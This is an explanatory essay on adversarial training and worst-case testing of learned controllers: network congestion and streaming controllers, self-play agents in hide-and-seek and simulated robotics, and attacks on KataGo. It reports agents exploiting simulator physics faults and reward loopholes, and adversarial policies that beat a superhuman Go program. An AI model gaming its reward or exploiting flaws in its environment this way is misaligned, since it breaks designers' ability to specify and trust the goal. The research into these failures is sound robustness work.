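| Trace | Reward of A | Reward of B | Best achievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100 | 85 | 100 |
| Sudden drop | 40 | 70 | 75 |
| Near-outage | 5 | 5 | 5 |

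An adversary looking for the lowest reward always picks the near-outage, where both controllers already do as well as possible. Regret avoids this by measuring how far a controller falls short of the best achievable result under the same conditions:

regret(π, c) = max over π′ of J(π′, R̃, c) − J(π, R̃, c)

Here c is the network trace and π′ is any policy that could have controlled it. Controller A has a regret of 35 on the sudden drop and zero elsewhere, so an adversary that maximises regret trains it on sudden drops. Controller B's highest regret is 15, on the steady trace. Minimising the worst regret therefore favours B, even though both controllers have the same worst reward, 5.

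The choice also matters for the goal a controller learns. In their mouse and cheese work, Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training a policy to maximize its worst-case reward can still teach it the wrong goal. This can happen when some mazes offer little reward even to the best policy, because the adversary can keep choosing those mazes.

Gilad, Jay and colleagues (2019), in *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples*, used reinforcement learning to generate network conditions in which a protocol does badly even though good performance is feasible. They applied the method to video streaming and congestion control, both to test protocols and to make learned ones more robust.

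### Letting an old rule choose the lessons

The best achievable reward can be expensive to calculate, and a controller may have no realistic way of reaching it. Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *GENET*, compare the controller with an ordinary hand-written rule instead:

gap(p) = R(rule, p) − R(controller, p)

p is a recipe for network conditions, such as a bandwidth between 2 and 3 megabits per second (Mbps) and a buffer of 5 to 10 seconds. Each R is the average reward over ten networks generated from that recipe. If the rule does much better than the controller, better performance is possible, and the controller may be able to learn it.

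Genet trains the controller for ten rounds, then tries 15 recipes to find one with a large gap. It chooses which recipes to try by Bayesian optimisation, which Facebook's engineers used to tune their reward. From then on, 30 per cent of the training networks come from the new recipe and the rest from the previous mixture. Genet repeats this nine times.

One streaming experiment shows why the team preferred a rule to the optimum as the benchmark for choosing training conditions. Bandwidth changed often but by small amounts in one set of traces, and rarely but by large amounts in another. The controller was further below the optimum on the first set, but extra training on that set barely improved its performance there and worsened it on the second. Training on the second set improved performance on both.

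On 200 new networks drawn from the full training range, Genet's controllers earned 8 to 25 per cent more reward than ordinarily trained ones in video streaming and 14 to 24 per cent more in congestion control. In load balancing, where the controller decides which server handles each request, the gain was 15 per cent. Xia and colleagues also rebuilt Gilad and colleagues' method for streaming, using the gap to the optimum and a penalty for jagged traces. Controllers trained with this method did worse than Genet's.

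The team then tested the streaming and congestion controllers on five real Internet paths, and Genet's versions beat their rivals in all but two cases. In one, the connection was so fast that every streaming algorithm could play the highest quality. In the other, the path had a deeper queue than any in training, and the congestion controller did worse than its rivals, so choosing harder conditions within the training range did not prepare it for conditions outside it.

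The rule also limits what the search can find. Cubic slows down sharply after random packet loss, so a learned controller rarely falls behind it on lossy links. A search that uses Cubic as the rule will seldom choose those links, even if the controller could still improve a lot on them.

### Finding faults without retraining

Adversarial conditions are useful for testing even when nobody retrains the protocol. Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues (2026), in *AdvNet*, extended the work of Gilad's team with a tool that searches for traces on which one protocol does much worse than a reference. When higher performance is better, the tool gives each trace the score

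(reference − target) / max(reference, target)

If the reference protocol reaches 80 Mbps and the protocol under test reaches 20 Mbps, the score is 0.75. A dead connection scores zero because neither protocol can send data over it.

The search varied bandwidth from 1 to 100 Mbps and delay from 5 to 100 milliseconds. Across two sets of tests that paired 17 Linux versions of TCP with one another, it found damaging conditions in 448 of 544 cases, so hand-written protocols evidently have weaknesses too. It also exposed two faults in the Linux kernel. One made TCP stop sending until a timer expired, and the other could make a connection slow down abruptly and not recover.

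Choosing the highest-scoring trace caused the same statistical problem as choosing the highest-scoring controller. Repeated runs of one trace in an emulator give slightly different results, so the top score among hundreds of traces is partly due to luck. Ahmed and colleagues therefore used a tenth of their computing time to retest the 25 leading traces. They dropped the lower-scoring half after each round until only a few remained, then kept retesting those. In their evaluation, this selection step improved the final result by 26 per cent.

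### Retraining Orca

Chen and colleagues used adversarial traces for both testing and retraining. Their adversary could set the link's bandwidth anywhere from 1 to 96 Mbps. At first it learned to jump between the two extremes in consecutive steps, which would easily hurt any controller. The team then capped the average change over a short window at 48 Mbps per step, which is still about half the range, so the traces could remain very uneven.

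The adversary's reward also needed redesigning. Orca's own reward is

[(throughput − λ × loss) / maximum bandwidth] × D

where λ sets the penalty for loss. D equals 1 until the round-trip time exceeds a chosen multiple of the shortest one seen, and then it falls. In early tests that distorted the controllers' delay measurements, the adversary earned the negative of this reward. It increased the delay of some controllers and reduced the throughput of others. The damage was hard to compare, because a controller that sends less also creates a shorter queue. The final adversary earned reward for unused capacity and paid a penalty when queuing delay fell below the controller's usual level.

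The team compared each controller's worst result with its average on random traces that obeyed the same limits. Link use in the worst result was 12 percentage points below that average for Orca, 7 points below for Canopy (whose training includes formally checked properties), and 17 to 30 points below for four hand-written protocols.

TCP LP, a low-priority protocol designed to give way when delay grows, had the largest loss. The adversary repeatedly raised and lowered the bandwidth, leaving a slightly longer queue each time, until TCP LP detected congestion and cut its sending window. When bandwidth rose again, the protocol was sending too slowly to use it. Part of this loss comes from TCP LP working as designed, because link use doesn't measure how well a protocol gives way to others.

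The team retrained Orca starting from the existing controller, giving it an adversarial trace 20 per cent of the time. They did not change its reward, network design or training algorithm.

| Test traces | Link use before | Link use after | Queuing delay before (ms) | Queuing delay after (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.58% | 94.65% | 12.65 | 12.86 |
| Synthetic | 94.11% | 95.12% | 14.18 | 21.03 |
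| Recorded | 83.21% | 83.89% | 29.41 | 30.09 |
| Adversarial | 85.49% | 91.66% | 61.54 | 57.83 |

On the adversarial trace, Orca used more of the link and had a shorter queue. On the synthetic traces, its link use rose by one percentage point and its queuing delay by 48 per cent. That trade-off suits a large download better than an online game. The added delay may barely lower Orca's reward, which penalises delay only above a threshold. If the shortest round trip took 20 milliseconds and the threshold were twice that, for instance, the first 20 milliseconds of queuing would not be penalised.

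The retrained Orca still had plenty of room to improve. On the same adversarial trace, plain Cubic used more of the link (95.37 per cent) with less queuing delay (51.25 milliseconds). The comparison is biased towards Cubic, because the adversary built that trace to defeat Orca.

The result also depended heavily on the share of adversarial traces:

| Share of adversarial traces | Link use on random traces | Link use on adversarial trace |
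|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.58% | 85.49% |
| 10% | 82.32% | 80.11% |
| 20% | 90.82% | 91.66% |
| 50% | 69.59% | 88.74% |
| 80% | 33.72% | 90.35% |
| 100% | 34.15% | 57.23% |

Shares of 10 and 100 per cent each made Orca worse on both kinds of trace. At 80 per cent, Orca handled the adversarial trace well but wasted two-thirds of the capacity on random ones. The irregular pattern suggests that chance also affects how a retrained copy turns out. (The paper gives two figures for random traces at the 20 per cent share, 94.65 and 90.82.) The team used this comparison to choose the share, so the 6-point gain on the adversarial trace is a best case.

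### Adding rules instead of retraining

Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, leave the trained controller unchanged and add rules that occasionally correct it. Their system, ReGuard, first searches for traces with high regret. They criticise earlier searches, including that of Gilad and colleagues, for targeting low reward, although Gilad's team said it looked for conditions where good performance is feasible.

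ReGuard can't compare a controller with every possible policy, so it uses a few strong alternatives. For Sage, a learned congestion controller, it runs BBR, Cubic and an older protocol called NewReno on identical copies of the link and takes the best result. For Pensieve, it tries every sequence of bitrates over the next few chunks, using the future bandwidth. For Park, a learned load balancer, it uses three simple rules for assigning jobs to servers.

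The best possible policy can't do worse than the best of these alternatives, so the measured regret is never higher than the true regret. Hè and colleagues also prove how close the search comes to the worst case:

regret found ≥ highest possible regret − ε − δ

Here ε is how far the search fell short of the highest measurable regret, and δ is how far the alternatives fell short of the best policy on the worst trace. If these are 3 and 2 points, the regret on the trace found is within 5 points of the regret on the worst trace. The proof doesn't give either number, so a poor search could miss much larger failures.

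Hè and colleagues report that the three controllers lost 43 to 64 per cent of the achievable performance on the traces the search found. Sage lost 63.8 per cent. The paper gives Park's loss as 43.5 per cent in one passage and 33.5 per cent in another. The detailed results for Pensieve use a logarithmic scale, on which its average gap was 4.84 on the traces the search found and 1.09 on ordinary traces.

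The traces revealed specific mistakes. Park sent 76 per cent of jobs to one slow server, although at least one fast server was idle when Park made 98 per cent of its decisions. Sage recovered too slowly after bandwidth dropped. When bandwidth returned to 150 Mbps after one long period of low bandwidth, Sage took 1.85 seconds to raise its window above 100 packets, while BBR's window passed 1,000 packets within 0.95 seconds.

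Pensieve's failures are harder to interpret. In the most extreme case, it chose the 4,300 kilobit-per-second version of a chunk on a connection that carried 1 kilobit per second. That four-second chunk would take nearly five hours to arrive, while the lowest-quality version would take 20 minutes. At a penalty of 4.3 points per second of stalling, the difference is about 69,000 points. Pensieve's average gap of 4.84 also corresponds to about 69,000 points on the ordinary scale.

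No viewer would wait for either version, and the regret is enormous because the score keeps counting seconds long after a viewer would have left. The trace was also far outside Pensieve's original training conditions, in which bandwidth never fell below 0.2 Mbps. ReGuard lets users restrict the search to realistic conditions, and a higher minimum bandwidth would exclude such cases.

To repair a controller, ReGuard compares the controller's decisions with those of the best alternative on each bad trace. It marks where the controller was too aggressive or too cautious, then learns simple rules for recognising those situations. One rule keeps Pensieve below 750 kilobits per second when the buffer is low, recent throughput is poor, recent downloads were very slow and the next chunk is large. If no rule applies, ReGuard leaves the controller's decision unchanged.

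In the first round, the rules closed 85.0 per cent of the gap for Pensieve, 80.0 per cent for Sage and 79.1 per cent for Park. After three rounds of searching and repairing, the gap the search could find for Sage fell from 63.8 to 3.8 per cent. The first-round rules also reduced the gap on ordinary traces by 19 to 36 per cent. They worked less consistently on traces from other search tools, closing more than 90 per cent of Sage's gap on traces from two of those tools but only 22 per cent of Pensieve's on traces from a tool called Indago.

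Retraining increased the gap on ordinary traces by up to 24.3 per cent for Pensieve, 81.1 per cent for Park and about 15-fold for Sage. Park's gap was only 0.29 per cent before retraining, so it would rise to about half a per cent. Sage's would rise from 1.66 per cent to about 25 per cent, which would matter a great deal.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Chen and colleagues found that retraining helped Orca with little downside, while Hè and colleagues found that it damaged ordinary performance. The mix of training traces may partly explain the difference. Orca's successful retraining kept 80 per cent ordinary traces, but when half or more of the traces were adversarial, Orca showed damage similar to what Hè and colleagues found. They fine-tuned their controllers on traces from one search method or from all of them together, and also tried Genet's curriculum.

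Chen and colleagues presented results for the best of the shares they tried, whereas Hè and colleagues reported the worst results among several retraining methods. Another difference is that Sage learns from recorded data, while Orca learned by interacting with an emulated link.

The studies also measured robustness against different baselines, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether learned controllers are robust. Chen and colleagues compared each controller with its own usual performance and found that the learned ones lost the least performance. Hè and colleagues compared each learned controller with the best alternative on the same trace and found large losses.

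Both findings can be true of one controller. On the trace built against Orca, its link use was 10 points below its usual level and 10 points below Cubic's. Cubic's worst drop was 19 points, on a trace built against another protocol. Orca is therefore the more robust of the two when measured by worst drop, but it still has a large avoidable failure when compared with Cubic on the same trace.

ReGuard searched only for failures of learned controllers, not for traces on which BBR fails and Sage succeeds, so its results don't show that hand-written protocols are safer overall. Its adversary for Sage could vary loss and delay as well as bandwidth, while the adversary that tested Orca controlled only bandwidth.

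### Robust at what?

Xia and colleagues and Hè and colleagues judged their controllers mainly by the reward. Chen and colleagues used link use and queuing delay, which correspond to two parts of Orca's reward. These results are good evidence that a controller can earn more reward on difficult networks, but not that the reward describes the right goal. If the reward is higher for the worse policy on every trace, training on harder traces can't correct it.

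A controller can have high regret even when it behaves well. Suppose a congestion controller shares a link equally with a Cubic sender, and its reward depends only on its own throughput, delay and loss. An aggressive alternative that drives Cubic off the link would earn more reward, so the fair controller would have high regret. A system like ReGuard would then learn a rule that makes the controller send more aggressively. Hè and colleagues left fairness between several senders to future work.

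An adversary can look for such faults if its score measures something that the reward leaves out. In one of AdvNet's tests, Ahmed and colleagues scored each trace by how much throughput an existing connection lost when a connection using the tested protocol joined it. In another, they found conditions in which the third version of BBR was more aggressive towards Cubic than the first version. A test like this could expose the missing term in Aurora's reward, but someone would still have to add the term before retraining.

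In the clearest experiment that measures both goals, Abdel Sadek and colleagues recorded how often the mouse reached the corner and how often it reached the cheese. After ordinary training with few mazes that separated the two, the mouse still reliably reached the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, so it could still navigate but had learned the wrong destination. One regret-maximising adversary prevented this even when the original mixture contained no such mazes, because it could edit a maze and move the cheese.

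All of this relied on a correct reward, and the researchers acknowledge that a real reward might be wrong in exactly these unusual cases. They also cite a warning that making a system more capable in new conditions without correcting its goal could make the outcome worse.

None of these networking studies ran an equivalent test for congestion control. In such a test, researchers would train two copies of a controller with Aurora's reward, one on ordinary traces and one on adversarial traces. They would then run each copy beside other senders and measure its reward and the throughput left for the other senders.

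## Can the adversary or the contest itself be exploited?

Self-play and adversarial training both depend on an opponent, which can mislead training in its own ways. Games and simulated physics show this most clearly because their rules define exactly who has won, so if a player trained this way still fails, the cause is not a poor proxy for the goal.

### Hide-and-seek in a faulty simulator

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. Agents could lock an object so that the other team could not move it. For the first 40 per cent of each game, the seekers could not move and neither team received any reward. At each step after that, the hiders received +1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received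 the opposite. The reward had no term for boxes or ramps.

After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. After 100 million, the seekers learned to climb in with a ramp, and 10 million games later the hiders learned to drag the ramps away and lock them. The researchers expected the contest to end there, but after 380 million games the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. This works only because the simulator lets an agent push itself along even when it is not touching the ground, so an agent that grips the box beneath it moves the box too.

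Competition made this fault useful to the seekers, who had little reason to ride boxes while they could still use ramps. The hiders responded by locking every box before building, although teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time.

According to Packt Hub's summary of the project, hiders also used errors in the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a ramp against a wall. In rare cases, hiders picked up a box and kept running away with it, until the researchers added a penalty for leaving the play area.

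The researchers stopped the endless running by changing the reward. Box riding remained possible, and the hiders could only defend against it. An opponent has a reason to block an exploit that makes it lose, but not one that helps both sides. Streaming contests like Zwei's offer even less protection, because the attempts never interact. An attempt that gains from a simulator error wins, and training makes its decisions more common.

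Agents can also surprise designers when the physics has no faults. In one variant, the seekers earned reward for eating food and the hiders lost the same amount. The researchers hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders found a good way to win within the rules as written. During the preparation phase, they pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in. They did much the same under every version of a penalty for going near the walls.

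### A blocker that never stands up

A player trained by self-play can also have weaknesses that its usual opponents never expose. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied simulated robots that had trained against older versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. They froze the policy of one robot, the victim, and trained a new opponent for 20 million steps solely to beat it.

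In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of games, while the new one won 86 per cent without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The researchers then hid the blocker's position from the runner by fixing those inputs at typical starting values. The blinded runner beat the new blocker in 99 per cent of games but lost 78 per cent of its games against the ordinary one. The new blocker had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed. Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1 per cent of the time, so unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the new blocker's wins.

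The attack did not always work. In sumo wrestling, where a player that falls over loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. This worked very well against one of three victims, but against the other two the adversary won less often than ordinary opponents did. It did even worse when the wrestlers had simpler, four-legged bodies, which gave it fewer joints to use to confuse the victim.

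Retraining the runner against the new blocker cut that blocker's win rate to about 10 per cent. The researchers then repeated the attack on the retrained runner, and the next adversary won at least as often as the first had. But it had to use a different method, tripping the runner by lying in its path.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

These robots were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have come from poor training. KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go, is far stronger than any human when it searches ahead. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to its internal numbers. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

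The first successful attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game early, when the scoring rules favoured the attacker. Its training used 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. After the researchers blocked the trick with a hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers' second attack exposed a deeper weakness. The attacker lets KataGo form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often just one move before. KataGo's search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines for each move. At 4,096 visits, which makes it much stronger than the best humans, it lost 97 per cent of games against this attacker. At 10 million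 visits, which can take over an hour per move, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

The attacker loses to amateur Go players. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from its game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo was rewarded for winning and it lost, so by the test used for the stopped car, this was a failure to generalise to an unfamiliar style of play, not reward hacking.

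### Three defences and the attacks that followed

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions containing such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version. The retrained attacker used a slightly different ring and won 47 per cent of games when the new version used 4,096 visits.

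In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others on later versions. The second alternated attack and repair for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the repaired program. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, to test whether the network's design caused the weakness. A convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, while a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

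The table shows how new attacks performed. The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
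| Practice positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of repair | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of repair | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of repair | Same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones and needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and one of its inputs marked the moves the rule forbids.

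Nearly all the other reliable attacks used rings. People can recognise these as versions of one trick and defend against each about equally well. KataGo learned to beat the versions it had practised against, but that skill did not carry over smoothly to new ones. The transformer result makes the old network design an unlikely cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is responsible.

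These win rates don't apply to current versions of KataGo, because each attack targeted a particular network. KataGo's training site announced a new, very strong large network in April 2026, but being stronger in ordinary games isn't evidence that the weakness is gone.

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulated humanoid robot. Software agents took turns revising attacks on the robot and defences against them. The defences fixed specific failures, but later attacks avoided them, for example by keeping a false sensor reading just below the level that would trigger the defence. The defended robot reached its goal in 11 of 90 runs with attacks that had stopped an undefended robot. It also reached its goal in only 14 of another 30 runs, in which the attacks had not stopped the undefended robot. The defences caused no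 failures when there was no attack, so some of them may have interacted badly with the attacks.

### Why self-play leaves gaps

A player learns from the situations its games reach. In self-play, both sides have the same habits, so if neither tries to surround a large ring, the network trains on few examples of one and is under little pressure to learn to judge it. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing an opponent with identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration. Zwei's 16 attempts have the same limitation, because they all come from one policy. If none builds up a large buffer, the contest can't show that one would have won.

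Contests can also be cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors. KataGo beats professionals, the ring attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the ring attacker. A player that learns only to beat its latest rival can repeat such a cycle without improving. Elo ratings don't reveal these cycles. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90 per cent of the time, all three get about the same rating, which wrongly implies that their games are even.

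Idealised forms of self-play provably reach a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues cite an argument that cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, should become rarer in real games as players improve, which makes KataGo's defeat more surprising.

Streaming controllers can form a cycle even when the rule for comparing them is perfectly consistent. In this invented example, no controller ever stalls, so the higher bitrate wins on each trace:

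| Trace | A (Mbps) | B (Mbps) | C (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Controller A beats B on two of the three traces, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. A designer who always switched to whichever controller beats the current one would go from A to C to B and back to A. Each switch would look like progress, even though all three controllers average 2 Mbps.

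### An adversary that builds impossible mazes

Adversarial training looks for situations that self-play misses, but an adversary rewarded for the learner's failure may make the task impossible, for example by cutting a network's bandwidth to zero. Suppose the adversary can build either a sealed maze, whose goal is unreachable, or a winding one that the learner solves 30 per cent of the time. If the learner earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, it averages 0 in the sealed maze and 0.3 in the winding one, so the adversary does better by building the sealed maze.

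| | Sealed maze | Winding maze |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's average reward | 0 | 0.3 |
| Best achievable reward | 0 | 1 |
| Adversary's reward for failure (the learner's reward with the sign reversed) | 0 | −0.3 |
| Adversary's reward for regret | 0 | 0.7 |

An adversary rewarded whenever the learner fails builds a sealed maze, where the goal can't be reached. The learner then earns 0 whatever it does, so it can't tell which actions are better and stops learning. Rewarding the adversary for regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the learner's score, leads it to build a winding maze that can be solved.

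In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a training method called PAIRED. Since the best achievable reward is usually unknown, they train a second solver alongside the learner and estimate regret as the second solver's reward minus the learner's. The adversary and the second solver both try to increase this difference. A sealed maze makes this difference zero because both solvers fail. If faster solutions earn more reward, the adversary gains most from the easiest maze that the second solver can finish and the learner can't, so the mazes get harder as the learner improves.

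The researchers tested the learners on human-designed mazes. On one called Labyrinth, PAIRED's learners succeeded in 40 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for those trained against a failure-seeking adversary and none for those trained on random mazes. On another, the success rates were 18 per cent, zero and zero. The researchers also trained a simulated one-legged robot while an adversary twisted its joints. When they removed the limit on the adversary's strength, the failure-seeking version drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task possible.

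Dennis and colleagues prove that minimising the worst regret yields a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, under two conditions. Some policy must be able to do this, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure must exceed the spread of rewards within each group. Rewards of 0 to 2 for failure and 8 to 10 for success would qualify. A streaming score usually has no such gap, since playback quality can fall anywhere between terrible and excellent.

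### Where regret misleads

PAIRED's regret estimate depends on the skill of its second solver. If neither solver can finish a difficult but solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero, the same as for a sealed maze. The proof that PAIRED minimises the worst regret assumes that the adversary and the second solver jointly find their best response to the learner. Without that coordination, Dennis and colleagues guarantee only that when no player can improve alone, the learner does at least as well as the second solver in every maze.

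Many later methods estimate regret without a second solver. One common estimate takes the highest reward the learner has earned on a task and subtracts the reward it now predicts it will earn. If the learner always earns 1 in a maze but predicts 0.6, the estimated regret is 0.4 although the true regret is zero. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested two such estimates on 2,500 robot navigation tasks. The estimates were more closely related to how often the robot succeeded than to how much it could still learn, so training kept returning to tasks it had already mastered. When tasks were simple enough to calculate the true regret, using it to choose tasks worked well.

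They proposed a simpler score for each task, p(1 − p), where p is the learner's success rate on it. The score is zero for tasks the learner always or never solves and highest at 50 per cent success. Training on high-scoring tasks beat the regret-based methods in four sets of tests, including on each learner's own worst tasks. But the score requires tasks with a clear success or failure, and it can't distinguish an impossible task from a possible one that the learner has never solved.

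Better estimates can correct some of these errors, though other sources of error remain. *TRACED* (2025) adds a term for mistakes in predicting how the environment will change, and proves that this reduces the worst-case error if the term has the right weight.

Even perfectly measured regret can mislead, because some regret is unavoidable. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the learner, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The correct choice earns 1 and the wrong one −1. The learner can only guess, so it averages 0 and has a regret of 1 in each maze. In ordinary mazes, success earns 0.9 and failure 0, so regret can't exceed 0.9. An adversary that maximizes regret therefore keeps choosing the T-shaped mazes, and the learner may never learn to solve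 the others.

Networks can pose the same problem. Two traces may be identical until just after the controller picks a bitrate, when throughput collapses on one and holds on the other. ReGuard's benchmark for Pensieve uses future bandwidth, so part of the measured regret may be impossible for any real controller to remove.

Beukman and colleagues' remedy is to solve the highest-regret tasks first, hold the learner's behaviour fixed in the situations those tasks produce, and repeat the contest on the remaining tasks. In their experiments, learning continued past the point where the usual method stalled. Covering every task this way would be impractical for a large system, and the method still needs a good estimate of regret.

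### The case for self-play

Self-play made KataGo's network competitive with top professionals even without search. Wang and colleagues note that self-play tends to remove the weaknesses that are easy to find, while the ones that remain can be rare in normal use. Many people had played and studied KataGo since 2019, but the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

Repeated repair also made some attacks harder. The original ring attacker won 97 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. After nine rounds of repair, a separately trained attacker levelled off at 4 per cent with the same amount of search. At 256 visits, however, this new attacker passed 60 per cent sooner than the original had learned to exploit the unrepaired program, so the extra protection depended on KataGo searching deeply. The last attacker in the series still won 42 per cent of games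 at 65,536 visits, using about a quarter of the computing used for the defender's whole training.

Defending against a known attack takes relatively little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as repairing KataGo. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, if researchers can find varied attacks with less computing. Training against a population of different opponents might also help, but it would take more computing.

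How much these weaknesses matter for a network controller depends on who might exploit them. The network conditions a viewer experiences are not chosen to trigger Pensieve's mistakes, so a streaming service can reasonably care more about average performance on realistic traces than about the worst trace an adversary could build. A congestion controller is more exposed because it shares links with other people's programs, and someone could train one of those programs to make it give up bandwidth.
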